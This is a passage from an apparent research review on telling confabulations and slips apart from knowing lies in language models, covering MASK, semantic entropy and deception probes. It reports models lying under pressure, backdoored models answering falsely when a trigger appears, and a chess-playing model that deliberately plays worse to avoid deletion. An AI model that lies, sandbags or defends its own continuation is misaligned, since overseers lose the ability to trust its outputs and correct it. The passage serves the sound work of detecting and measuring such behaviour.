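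Larger models also fail to use what they know. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions called Scientist QA. Each question gives a description that fits two similar scientists until a final fact rules one out. In a simplified example, the model has to choose whether a physicist and university teacher who did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. For each item, the researchers also asked two short, separate questions, one testing the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist and the other testing whether the right scientist fitted.

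With little room to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 699 times, an error rate of 23.9%. In 424 of these cases (61%), it answered both of the short questions correctly. Knowledge still helped, since the error rate was 19% when the model got both short questions right and 40% otherwise. With more room to reason, the model made 182 errors, and it answered both short questions correctly in 36% of them.

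Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the share of errors made despite two right answers ranged from 36% to 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest shares. It made fewer than 100 errors in each setting, and its developer's models had helped write the questions.

When Hu and colleagues put profiles of both scientists in the prompt, Sonnet's errors fell from 699 to five. Sonnet could compare the two people when given the facts, so its difficulty was recalling the relevant fact while making the choice. The errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't explain them.

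### Why rewording is not enough

If GPT-3.5 hadn't been told to lie about the capital of France, it would presumably have answered "Paris" rather than "New York City". Under Kim and colleagues' rule, the lie would count as a semantic illusion, because a different prompt brought out the right answer. A neutral question brings out the right answer after both a slip and a knowing misstatement, so rewording can identify a likely confabulation but can't tell the other two apart.

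Some of the errors that Simhi and colleagues induced in models are ambiguous for this reason. In one prompt, the model answers as Bob, the less able of two students, who needs only two of four answers right to pass a test. A wrong answer may be a mistake, or the model may be answering as Bob would. Three wrong answers at the start of a prompt could confuse a model, or they could set a pattern that it continues while still representing the truth.

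To tell these cases apart, a tester has to change the incentive to give a false answer and keep the rest of the prompt the same. If the error is a slip, right answers should be about as common with the incentive as without it. If the model is knowingly misstating the fact, right answers should be rare with the incentive and become common again when it is removed.

*BeliefScope* (2026) used a related design that varied evidence and pressure independently. A model may change its answer because it has learned something, because a user pushed it, or because it reacted against the push. The paper found that an average effect near zero can hide large shifts in opposite directions on different groups of questions. Someone investigating a particular statement should therefore repeat the question that produced it many times, instead of relying on the model's average behaviour across questions.

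### The MASK benchmark

Ren and colleagues built MASK around a change of incentive. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a checkable answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has five steps:

1. The model answers a pressure prompt, which people wrote by hand to give it a reason to state a falsehood.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers the plain question three times, plus two related ones for yes-or-no matters.
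3. A second language model works out what each reply commits the first one to. "Some people say" commits it to nothing, while "all scientific evidence indicates" does.
4. A program compares the statement under pressure, *S*, with the belief from the neutral questions, *B*. If they differ, the example counts as a lie. If the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief, it counts as neither honest nor a lie.
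5. The program separately compares *B* with the truth to measure accuracy.

The fourth step doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is true. If a model gives a different birthday each time, it has no belief to contradict, so its answer can't be counted as a lie. A model that repeats a common misconception under pressure is counted as honest.

In some examples, the prompt contains the fact, so neutral questions are unnecessary. In one, the model plays a media specialist for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination. Its manager wants it to talk about a packaging defect instead. When asked about the recall, one model blamed the packaging.

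The procedure is reasonably reliable. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

Honesty scores have risen a great deal since the original tests in 2025, when models lied in 13% to 63% of examples. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard reports honesty on 500 private examples as 100 minus the percentage of lies. In October 2026, the highest score was 96.28 and the lowest was 42.40. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.33 with reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.13 with reasoning and 72.27 without, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 44.53.

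The score is flawed because a model with no consistent belief can't lie, so ignorance raises its score. The forum post *smarter models lie less* also points this out. The full results from 2025, below, show how much this matters. The last column gives lies as a share of the examples counted as either honest or a lie.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies among classified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
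| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |

The tiny Llama model scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the official honesty measure (86.9 against 73.4). But the Llama model seldom had both a clear answer and a consistent belief, and when it did, it lied about half the time.

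MASK can also count a slip as a lie. A pressure prompt differs from the neutral question in length, setting and wording as well as in incentive, and any of these might cause an error. This hardly mattered when models lied in half of the examples. But when the lie rate is below 4%, slips could account for a large part of it, because the small models Simhi and colleagues tested got at least 4% of known answers wrong with no incentive.

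A stricter version of Ren and colleagues' test runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts a lie if any run produces one. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate from 26.6% to 42.1%. Some of that increase may be real, but running each prompt ten times also makes it more likely that a slip will be counted as a lie.

### Random changes and stubborn answers

Hopkins and colleagues used the same comparison in the lie-detection dataset they built at Anthropic in 2026. After eliciting a belief and applying pressure, they also asked "Are you sure?" to see whether the model stood by its answer. In one scenario, a chess program learns that its operators will delete it if its rating goes above 1200. It passes over a move leading to mate in two, picks a worse one and sticks to it when asked to reconsider.

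A model that sticks to a false answer when asked again could be lying or sincere, though. If it has a reason to lie, it should keep lying while that reason remains, and if it believes the answer, it has no reason to retract it. Asking again mainly helps to remove unstable answers, which the model drops at the first challenge.

Unstable answers were a serious problem in the tests of sycophancy, in which researchers see whether a model adopts a user's wrong opinion. Adding an opinion to a prompt sometimes changed the answer at random, in either direction. The researchers first labelled every change towards the user's opinion as a lie, and so counted random variation as dishonesty. If 12 answers in 100 moved towards the opinion and nine moved away from it, only about three would need an explanation other than chance.

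GPT-5 reviewed the labels under instructions that excluded honest mistakes but also defined a lie partly as a conflict with the recorded correct answer. If GPT-5 relied too heavily on that answer, it could still have labeled ignorance as lying. It agreed with a human reviewer on eight out of ten factual examples, but ten examples are too few to tell how common such mistakes are.

How often a model lied depended more on the setting than on the model's size. Every model lied in over 76% of the cases that gave it a reason to hide an ability, but in less than about a third of the sycophancy cases. A model's overall lie rate is therefore weak evidence of whether it lied in a particular conversation.

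### Ten neutral prompts and ten pressured ones

Suppose three models have each given the wrong birthday for the same man. In the combined test, a tester asks each model for the date in ten neutral wordings, then repeats the ten questions with an added instruction to protect the man's privacy by inventing a date. These hypothetical counts show a typical result for each kind of error.

| | Right answers, neutral | Right answers, pressured | Fall in right answers |
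|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Error despite knowledge | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 |
| Knowing misstatement | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 |

The neutral column identifies the confabulating model but not the lying one, because the other two models both answer correctly. The pressured column can't separate confabulation from lying either, because both of those models get nearly everything wrong. The knowing misstatement can be identified only by the drop in accuracy from the neutral column to the pressured one.

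The counts also show how badly Huan and colleagues' formula for lying, from *Can LLMs Lie?*, can mislead when a model doesn't know the answer:

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

Because the "lying intent" comes from the prompt, the formula uses only the pressured column. It gives 0.4 for the slip, 0.9 for the knowing misstatement and 1.0 for the confabulation, which makes the model that doesn't know the date appear to lie the most.

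Huan and colleagues do say in the text that they mean questions to which the model knows the answer, and in one experiment they enforce this by keeping only questions that the model got wrong less than 10% of the time without an incentive. The formula itself contains no such filter. A simple repair is to subtract the pressured rate of right answers from the neutral one:

P(truth | neutral) − P(truth | lying intent)

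This gives 0 for the confabulation, 0.1 for the slip and 0.9 for the knowing misstatement. A refusal still counts as a lie, because it isn't a true answer either, so refusals need a separate count, as in MASK.

MASK would handle two of the three cases well. The confabulating model would probably give three different dates, so MASK would record no belief, and it would record a lie for the lying model nine times in ten. The model that slips is harder to classify. If its replies are independent, it has about a 34% chance of giving the right date three times in a row (0.7³) and then a 40% chance of getting it wrong under pressure, so MASK would record a lie about 14% of the time.

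Ten prompts of each kind are enough to reveal a large effect. A fall from ten right answers to one is very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.0001 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). A fall from seven to two is less convincing (*p* = 0.07), so testing a model that knows the answer only loosely and also lies about it would take more prompts.

The tester should add two sets of control prompts. One keeps the story about privacy but leaves out the instruction to invent a date. If the model also gives fewer right answers to these prompts, the story itself may be confusing it. In the other set, the story makes the true date useful, perhaps because the man needs it for a passport application. A model that knowingly misstated the date should then give the right one again.

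Even with these controls, the counts can mislead. A model that learned the wrong date from a widely copied web page would score 0 of 10 in both columns, just like a model that made the date up, though it would repeat the same date. A model that learned in training to hide the true date from everyone could also produce these counts. Re-elicitation can expose a lie only if the tester can remove the incentive to lie, and no neutral prompt exists for this model because the incentive is in its weights.

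### Does pressure change the answer or the belief?

Comparing the two columns assumes that the model believes the same thing in both. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it may not. A model under pressure might sincerely accept the prompt's version of events and so contradict its earlier answer without lying. It might also treat the prompt as fiction and say false things as an actor would, which isn't lying either.

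In their best example of a changed belief, they told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning and stopped only when they presented convincing evidence or used prompts resembling jailbreaks. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so it seems unlikely that Gemini was merely obeying the system prompt. A tester who had recorded "I am Gemini" as the model's belief would have labelled its claim to be Qwen a lie, though the claim may have been sincere.

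MASK prompts seem to work differently. One casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, beginning "I snap to attention". Most of the models Smith and colleagues tested rated MASK prompts as unlikely to occur in real use. When the researchers told models they could stop role-playing and asked about the prompts, the models almost always answered out of character.

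The model's readiness to abandon a role when invited to stop counts against the view that MASK measures deception. But it partly answers the worry about belief, because a model that abandons a role so readily probably hadn't come to believe it. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, because the invitation itself might make the model notice that the scene is fictional.

Even if the definition leaves out intent, it is debatable whether a line of fiction is a false statement, and a knowing falsehood still requires a belief. In an ordinary conversation, a tester can find out what a model believes by rephrasing the question. But a model that is keeping up a lie will also lie when asked again, so the tester has to infer its present belief from what it says elsewhere.

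*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as any change in what a model says it believes, or in how it acts, after it has read more text. Every lie under pressure would count as a change of belief by this definition, so a purely behavioural definition can't distinguish the two.

Ren and colleagues tried to write prompts that would not change what the models actually believed. They excluded prompts that cited new evidence or a well-researched thesis, and they preferred events from years covered by the models' training data. This removes the most obvious reasons for a model to change its mind, but taking on a role might still change a belief without any evidence. Hopkins and colleagues consider this possible in their own data, and suggest that a model playing a company's spokesperson may hold different beliefs for as long as it plays the part.

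Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this more directly. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and gave them statements the figure would have believed but that are considered false today, such as "light travels through an ether". They used probes to measure how true the models represented these statements to be, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

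Prompting the models to role-play changed what they said but had little effect on these readings. Even fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the readings by only 0.05. When challenged, the fine-tuned model defended the character's false beliefs 14% of the time.

Other kinds of training had a deeper effect. In a version of the same model that had become broadly misaligned, the readings for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Across all topics, this version defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them when answering 82% of follow-up questions. Unlike a role in a prompt, which mostly changes a model's answers, training can therefore change what the model represents as true.

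The role did affect the readings somewhat. Under every method, falsehoods that the character would have accepted scored higher, relative to the model's usual readings, than falsehoods he would have rejected. None of the prompts offered a reward for lying, so the study is evidence about role-play more than about pressure. Still, it makes misreporting the better explanation when a model contradicts a well-known fact in a role someone has just given it. The explanation is less clear for a claim about the model's own identity, because the model has little besides its training and the prompt to indicate which model it is.

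Sturgeon and colleagues used follow-up questions that any tester could copy. If the model in the privacy example sincerely believes the invented birthday, it should use that date to work out the man's star sign, for example. If it gave the wrong birthday but the right star sign, that would suggest it still had the true date. A wrong star sign would prove little, since a model with a reason to hide the birthday has much the same reason to hide anything that reveals it.

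## What uncertainty measures can and cannot show

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, no date seemed to have much more support inside the model than the others. A model that knows the date but gives a false one seems to be in the opposite position, since it has a settled answer and should show little uncertainty. This suggests an easy test, which measures the model's uncertainty and classifies an uncertain falsehood as a confabulation and a certain one as a lie.

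The test works only if models are uncertain when they lack an answer and certain when they misstate what they know. Neither condition holds reliably, and researchers have plenty of evidence about the first but very little about the second.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A simple way to measure uncertainty is to ask a question many times and see how much the answers vary. But "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are the same answer, and a program that compares only the words would count three. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a test for confabulation. It has three steps:

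1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with enough randomness that its replies can differ.
2. Group the replies that mean the same thing. Two replies belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model decides.
3. Work out the share *p* of replies in each group and calculate −Σ *p* log *p*.

Suppose a model gives ten replies about Kalai's birthday. Four of them mean 3 July, though each words it differently. Using natural logarithms, the calculation looks like this:

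| Meaning | Replies | *p* | −*p* log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| 15 June | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 1 January | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 30 September | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.280 |

Ten replies that all meant "Paris" would score 0, and ten replies that each gave a different birthday would score 2.303, the maximum for ten replies. If the program had compared wording instead of meaning, and every reply was worded differently, both sets would have scored 2.303.

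This version only counts replies, so anyone with access to a chatbot can use it. The standard version weights each reply by the probability the model gave it, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

They tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life science and simple mathematics questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy that ignored meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model how likely its answer was to be true scored 0.698.

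Grouping can go wrong when answers differ in detail. One model, asked when a television service launched, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues also use "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude lies told in pursuit of a reward and mistakes a model learned from bad data, and they don't claim that semantic entropy detects either. The 0.790 figure measures how well the method finds wrong answers, not how well it tells confabulations from lies, because nothing in the questions gave the models a reason to lie.

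When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues, who give this example, call it a confabulation. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, it would be an error despite knowledge, because some of the replies were right. High semantic entropy shows that a model hasn't settled on one answer, but it doesn't show whether the right answer is among those the model gives.

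### Wrong answers that repeat

Some models give the same wrong answer every time. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that, in ten new samples for each of a set of confident errors, the model repeated the same invented name in 68.4% of cases. On base models, which have only been pretrained, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78. On instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally talk to, the AUROC was 0.51.

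Instruction tuning doesn't always make the measure fail, since the models in Farquhar and colleagues' main tests were also instruction-tuned. Sampling temperature may explain part of the difference in results, because a higher temperature makes replies more varied. *The Alignment Paradox* used a temperature of 0.7 to test whether errors repeated, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1.

But temperature can't be the whole explanation. In a small test of 50 questions with five replies each, *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that all the replies agreed on 62% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 38% at 1.5. When all the replies agree, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so on these questions it can't tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

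Common misconceptions cause the same problem. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers varied more than right ones, with an average entropy of 0.115 against 0.060, but both figures are close to zero.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to say "I don't know" does so with low entropy, as it does when it states a fact it knows well. On questions about citations, the usual relationship was reversed. A tester should therefore remove refusals before calculating anything and should not assume a threshold chosen on one kind of question will work on another.

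### Certain errors by models that know the answer

A repeated falsehood might seem more suspicious if we knew the model had the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They selected questions whose answers a model knew, much as Simhi, Herzig and colleagues had, then put a short introduction before each one. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. This introduction gives no reason to lie, and an example with a correct answer follows it. The models still got some of the questions wrong.

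The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first word or word piece of the answer, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still classed as certain, and many right answers were classed as uncertain even though the model had the relevant knowledge.

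Instruction tuning made the errors look more certain. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Errors from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 looked as certain as those from the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

When the researchers changed the introduction, the errors Llama made with certainty, as measured by the probability of the first token, overlapped by 27% on one set of trivia questions. Random samples of the same number of its errors overlapped by less than 4%, so the certain errors weren't simply noise.

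*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model had the relevant knowledge and whether it was certain of its answer. Models made all four kinds of error. Errors made with certainty despite having the knowledge again made up a substantial share, from 9% to 43%.

To check their classification of what the models knew, the researchers altered the models' activations in a way meant to bring out stored answers. This reduced errors by up to 22% on questions where the model had seemed to know the answer, but by less than 8% on the others. The result supports the classification and makes it less likely that the high-certainty errors came from a simple lack of knowledge.

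The grid has no separate category for lies. Simhi and colleagues call errors that conflict with a model's knowledge "dishonest", but in the child's prompt the model has nothing to gain from a false answer. This report calls these errors despite knowledge. A tester who saw only that a model knew the answer and was certain of a different one would mistake many of these errors for lies.

### What hallucination detectors pick up

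To learn which kinds of error existing methods catch, Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They used the errors they had sorted by re-elicitation and gave each method only the original question. Seven of the methods estimate uncertainty, and the table gives their average scores. A higher score indicates more strongly that the reply is a hallucination.

| | Confabulation | Error despite knowledge | Expressed uncertainty |
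|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, answer-only instructions | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed, answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Average score, with "I don't know" invited | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed, with "I don't know" invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the models would express doubt themselves, where a user needs a detector least. They also missed half of the confabulations that remained when the models were allowed to answer that they did not know.

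The figure of 50.4% is rough because the methods varied greatly and only 4% of errors still counted as confabulations after the invitation. The direction makes sense, though, because a model that gives a false answer even when it could easily have said "I don't know" is unlikely to show much doubt in its output.

Performance also depended on which signal a method used. Methods that read doubt from the model's words were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Methods that read internal states found confabulations better than the other uncertainty methods did. They were also better at finding confabulations than at finding errors the model made despite knowing the answer. Each group contained only two to four methods, so these results support examining internal states more than they support a ranking of techniques.

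A model's wording gives little indication of whether its answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models used hedges such as "I think" or "probably" in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, but hedging separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.56. When a question left out information needed to answer it, models stated an assumption or mentioned the gap in 27 of the 471 answers they attempted.

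### Why a guess can look certain

Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess also helps explain why guesses can look so certain. Under the usual benchmark scoring, a model with probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining.

Now suppose a wrong answer loses *L* points, while "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for guessing becomes *q* − (1 − *q*)*L*, which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of one point, guessing has a better expected score than "I don't know" only if *q* is above 50%. With a penalty of three points, *q* must be above 75%.

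| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can decide whether to guess. To show what happens without a penalty, they compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a factual benchmark. The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers nearly everything and gets over three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

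The same scoring also rewards repetition, as the ten birthday replies show. Suppose each date's share in that table matches its chance of being right. A model that picks each date as often as the table shows will be right 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), while one that always says 3 July will be right 40% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favours always giving the most likely answer, which lowers the semantic entropy from 1.28 to 0 without teaching the model anything about the birthday. It is uncertain whether this happened to the models in *The Alignment Paradox*.

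Even in stronger models, many guesses still vary from one reply to the next. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and withheld the answer if the model judged its two replies inconsistent. This simple method, which is related to semantic entropy, reduced errors for all four models, but it also removed some right answers, which lowered their accuracy scores.

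### What a stated confidence refers to

Instead of sampling, a tester could ask the model how confident it is. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tried this with 14 models and 3,000 questions that the models should have been unable or unlikely to answer. Some questions were about invented people and places, events after the model's training, or very obscure facts. Others asked for a value that the researchers had blacked out of a supplied document.

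The Epistemic Honesty Quotient combines three scores: how often a model abstains or hedges, how often it avoids an unqualified falsehood, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it answers without qualification. It measures only behaviour, not what a model knows internally. The combined scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. An inability to read the documents doesn't explain this range, since the models answered 99.2% of the test questions correctly when the missing values were restored.

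How often a model abstained or hedged was only loosely related to how well calibrated it was (*r* = 0.33, with an interval that included zero). Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86% of questions but had a calibration score of 0.58, while GPT-5.4-mini did so on only 28% and scored 0.63. A model that often abstains or hedges may therefore still give unreliable confidence figures when it does answer.

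These scores depend on a program that sorted the replies into four types, and it agreed only moderately with human readers (kappa 0.41). In a sample checked by hand, its estimate of how often models held back was about 14 percentage points too low.

A more basic problem is knowing what a stated confidence refers to. The researchers told models to report a confidence of 0 if they gave no answer. The models did so after 7% to 80% of their abstentions. Some instead reported figures such as 0.95, which apparently referred to confidence in the decision to abstain.

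The questions about invented people and places would help test the inference at the start of this section. No model can know the answer, so any specific answer must be made up, unless the model is confusing the name with a real one. Researchers could compare a model's uncertainty on these answers with its uncertainty on deliberate lies about well-known facts.

### Uncertainty in lies

Few researchers have measured uncertainty in lies. The most detailed measurements come from *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026). The paper asked three open models to rate numerically how likely each answer was to be true, which it calls belief, and how firmly they could defend it, which it calls commitment. Some prompts told the models to state falsehoods. Others, including prompts from MASK, only put them under pressure. Another model read the reasoning and the answers to decide which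 were deceptive.

When the models lied on instruction, their reported beliefs averaged 0.05 to 0.12 on a scale that started at 0.05. Their commitment was higher and easy to change. On one benchmark, Qwen3-32B's commitment to its lies rose from 0.44 to 0.85 when the prompt asked for the highest confidence it could justify, while its belief stayed at the bottom of the scale.

Lying models score very low on this measure of belief in what they say, which is the reverse of what the simple test assumes. But low belief in an answer is different from uncertainty about it. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is guessing should give its answer a probability of around 50%. A model that gives its own answer 5% gives the opposite answer 95%, which is good evidence of a knowing misstatement. A low probability is less useful evidence when the question asks for someone's birthday, because an honest guesser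 should also give any particular date a probability close to zero.

Low belief also distinguished deceptive answers from others when nobody had asked for a falsehood, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. This difference didn't depend entirely on the original prompt, since in a fresh conversation the two models still gave their deceptive answers lower average beliefs (0.16 to 0.56) than their other answers (0.77 to 0.81). However, Asad and colleagues did not compare deceptive answers with confabulations, so we can't tell from these scores whether belief would separate the two.

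Word probabilities gave no consistent sign of lying. On one benchmark, instructing the models to plainly state a falsehood lowered Qwen's average entropy per token from 1.11 to 0.98 but raised GPT-OSS-20B's from 0.76 to 0.92. These averages cover everything the models wrote, including their reasoning, so they measure uncertainty about wording as much as about the answer.

Lies that come from training can look different. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger. When the trigger was a woman's name, average belief in the false answers was 0.84 for a version of Gemma and 0.87 for a version of Qwen. For this version of Qwen, neither stated confidence nor token probabilities separated false answers from true ones better than chance. The false answers may not be knowing misstatements,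 since the models reported them as true.

Lies may also be less stable than the simple test assumes, since a model can have the correct information and still be inconsistent about stating it. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) describes scenarios in which a model recommends either an honest or a deceptive course of action. After small changes in wording, honest recommendations rarely changed, but a substantial share of the deceptive ones became honest. Deceptive recommendations were also unstable when the researchers resampled the answer or perturbed the model's activations.

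A model that lies every time may tell different lies. If it is instructed to protect Kalai's privacy by inventing a birthday, it could produce exactly the ten replies in the table and score 1.28, the same as a model that does not know the birthday. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so a model that always lies would have an entropy of 0.

### What high and low readings rule out

If a model's answers to the disputed prompt vary widely, a tester can largely rule out a memorised misconception or a lie that the model always tells the same way, because either would produce a fixed answer. The model could still be inventing a new lie each time. To exclude that, the tester has to measure semantic entropy on a neutral version of the question that gives the model no incentive to lie. If the answers vary there too, the model probably has no stored date to conceal.

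An exception arises when a model knows that a date is wrong without knowing the right one. If a model knows only that Kalai was born in autumn, it might give ten different autumn dates to a neutral question and score the maximum of 2.303. If it then says "3 July" under pressure, it is stating something it represents as false. The tester can catch this by reading the answers as well as the score.

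A low uncertainty reading rules out only a guess that changes each time. The model may be right, or it may be repeating a misconception, a favourite guess, a slip or a lie. The most informative result is a low reading on the neutral question and a different answer under pressure. Even then, the model's consistency under pressure adds little, because a lying model could invent a new date every time.

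## What truth and deception probes read

Uncertainty measures can't distinguish a repeated lie from a repeated mistake, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time in both cases. Its activations might differ between the two, though. If the model represents "3 July" as false while stating it, a probe might detect this.

Researchers have built many truth and deception probes, and some separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly. These scores are hard to interpret because a probe learns whatever distinguishes its two groups of training examples, and lies usually differ from honest answers in several ways.

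### A direction from two averages

The simplest probe uses a difference of means. Researchers run a model on a set of lies and a set of honest answers, record the activations *h* at one layer and one token, average each set and subtract:

*v* = mean(*h* for lies) − mean(*h* for honest answers)

The result is a direction in activation space, *v*. To score a new answer, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in *v* and add up the products. They then classify the answer by whether its score is above or below a threshold, such as the midpoint between the two groups' average scores.

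*Can LLMs Lie?* uses a variant with 200 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for a lie and the other for the truth, and the method computes the main direction in which the paired activations differ. Most of the other probes below use logistic regression, which adjusts *v* and a constant *b* until 1/(1 + e^−(*v*·*h* + *b*)) is close to 1 for lies and close to 0 for honest answers.

An invented example with two activations shows what can go wrong. Suppose the first is 1 when the prompt tells the model to lie, the second is 1 when the model represents its answer as false, and each is 0 otherwise. All the training lies follow an instruction to lie, and none of the honest answers do. Subtracting the average for honest answers from the average for lies gives *v* = (1, 1), and the midpoint between the two groups' dot products with *v* is 1.

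| Answer | Told to lie | Represented as false | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer from the training set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie from the training set | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| True answer despite an instruction to lie | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lie without an instruction | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probe gives the true answer in the third row the same score as the lie in the fourth. But it would perfectly separate lies from honest answers on any test in which every lie followed an instruction and no honest answer did. A real layer has thousands of activations, and nobody knows beforehand which track the instruction and which track the truth.

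### Three training contrasts

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt eight published probes, which differed mainly in their training data. Most of the probes rely on one of three contrasts.

A statement probe learns to separate true statements from false ones, such as sentences that put a city in the right or wrong country. In the original version, the model only reads these sentences, so it never lies. Von Klinski and colleagues also placed the same sentences in the model's own replies and read the activations at the end of the reply. On Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the AUROC for detecting falsehoods told in role-play from 0.63 to 0.90.

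An instruction probe learns to separate honest from deceptive instructions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published one in 2025 that later studies often use for comparison. They trained it on the same scientific facts placed after instructions to be honest and after instructions to be dishonest. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the facts were all true, so the probe learned about dishonesty without any false statements.

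A follow-up probe reads the model's activations as it answers a question about its own honesty. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute introduced one in *Did You Lie?* They told models to be honest, to lie and later confess, or to lie and later deny it, then asked which country a famous city is in. After each answer, they asked whether the model had lied and recorded its activations at the word "yes" or "no". Some of the lying models answered "no", just as the honest ones did, so the probe could not rely on that word alone.

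| Probe | What researchers vary | What else may vary with it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Whether a sentence is true | How probable the sentence is |
| Instruction | Whether the prompt asks for dishonesty | The wording of the prompt |
| Follow-up | Whether the previous answer was a lie | The instruction that led to the lie |

### Disagreement without lying

Much of the work from 2022 to 2024 used statement probes on models that are now very old. Burns and colleagues found in 2022 that probes answered questions slightly more accurately than the models' own outputs. Some researchers concluded that models "know" an answer is false and give it anyway, and Azaria and Mitchell titled a 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

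*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) checked whether lying was the right explanation. The researchers tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on yes-or-no questions, science exam questions and a collection of true and false claims called CREAK. For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model's output and a linear probe assigned to the right answer.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 20%, while the probe gives "no" 90%. They call this confident disagreement "deception", in quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intends anything. If the output is confidently wrong but the probe is unsure, they call it confabulation. They use "heterogeneity" for cases where the probe does better on some questions and the output does better on others.

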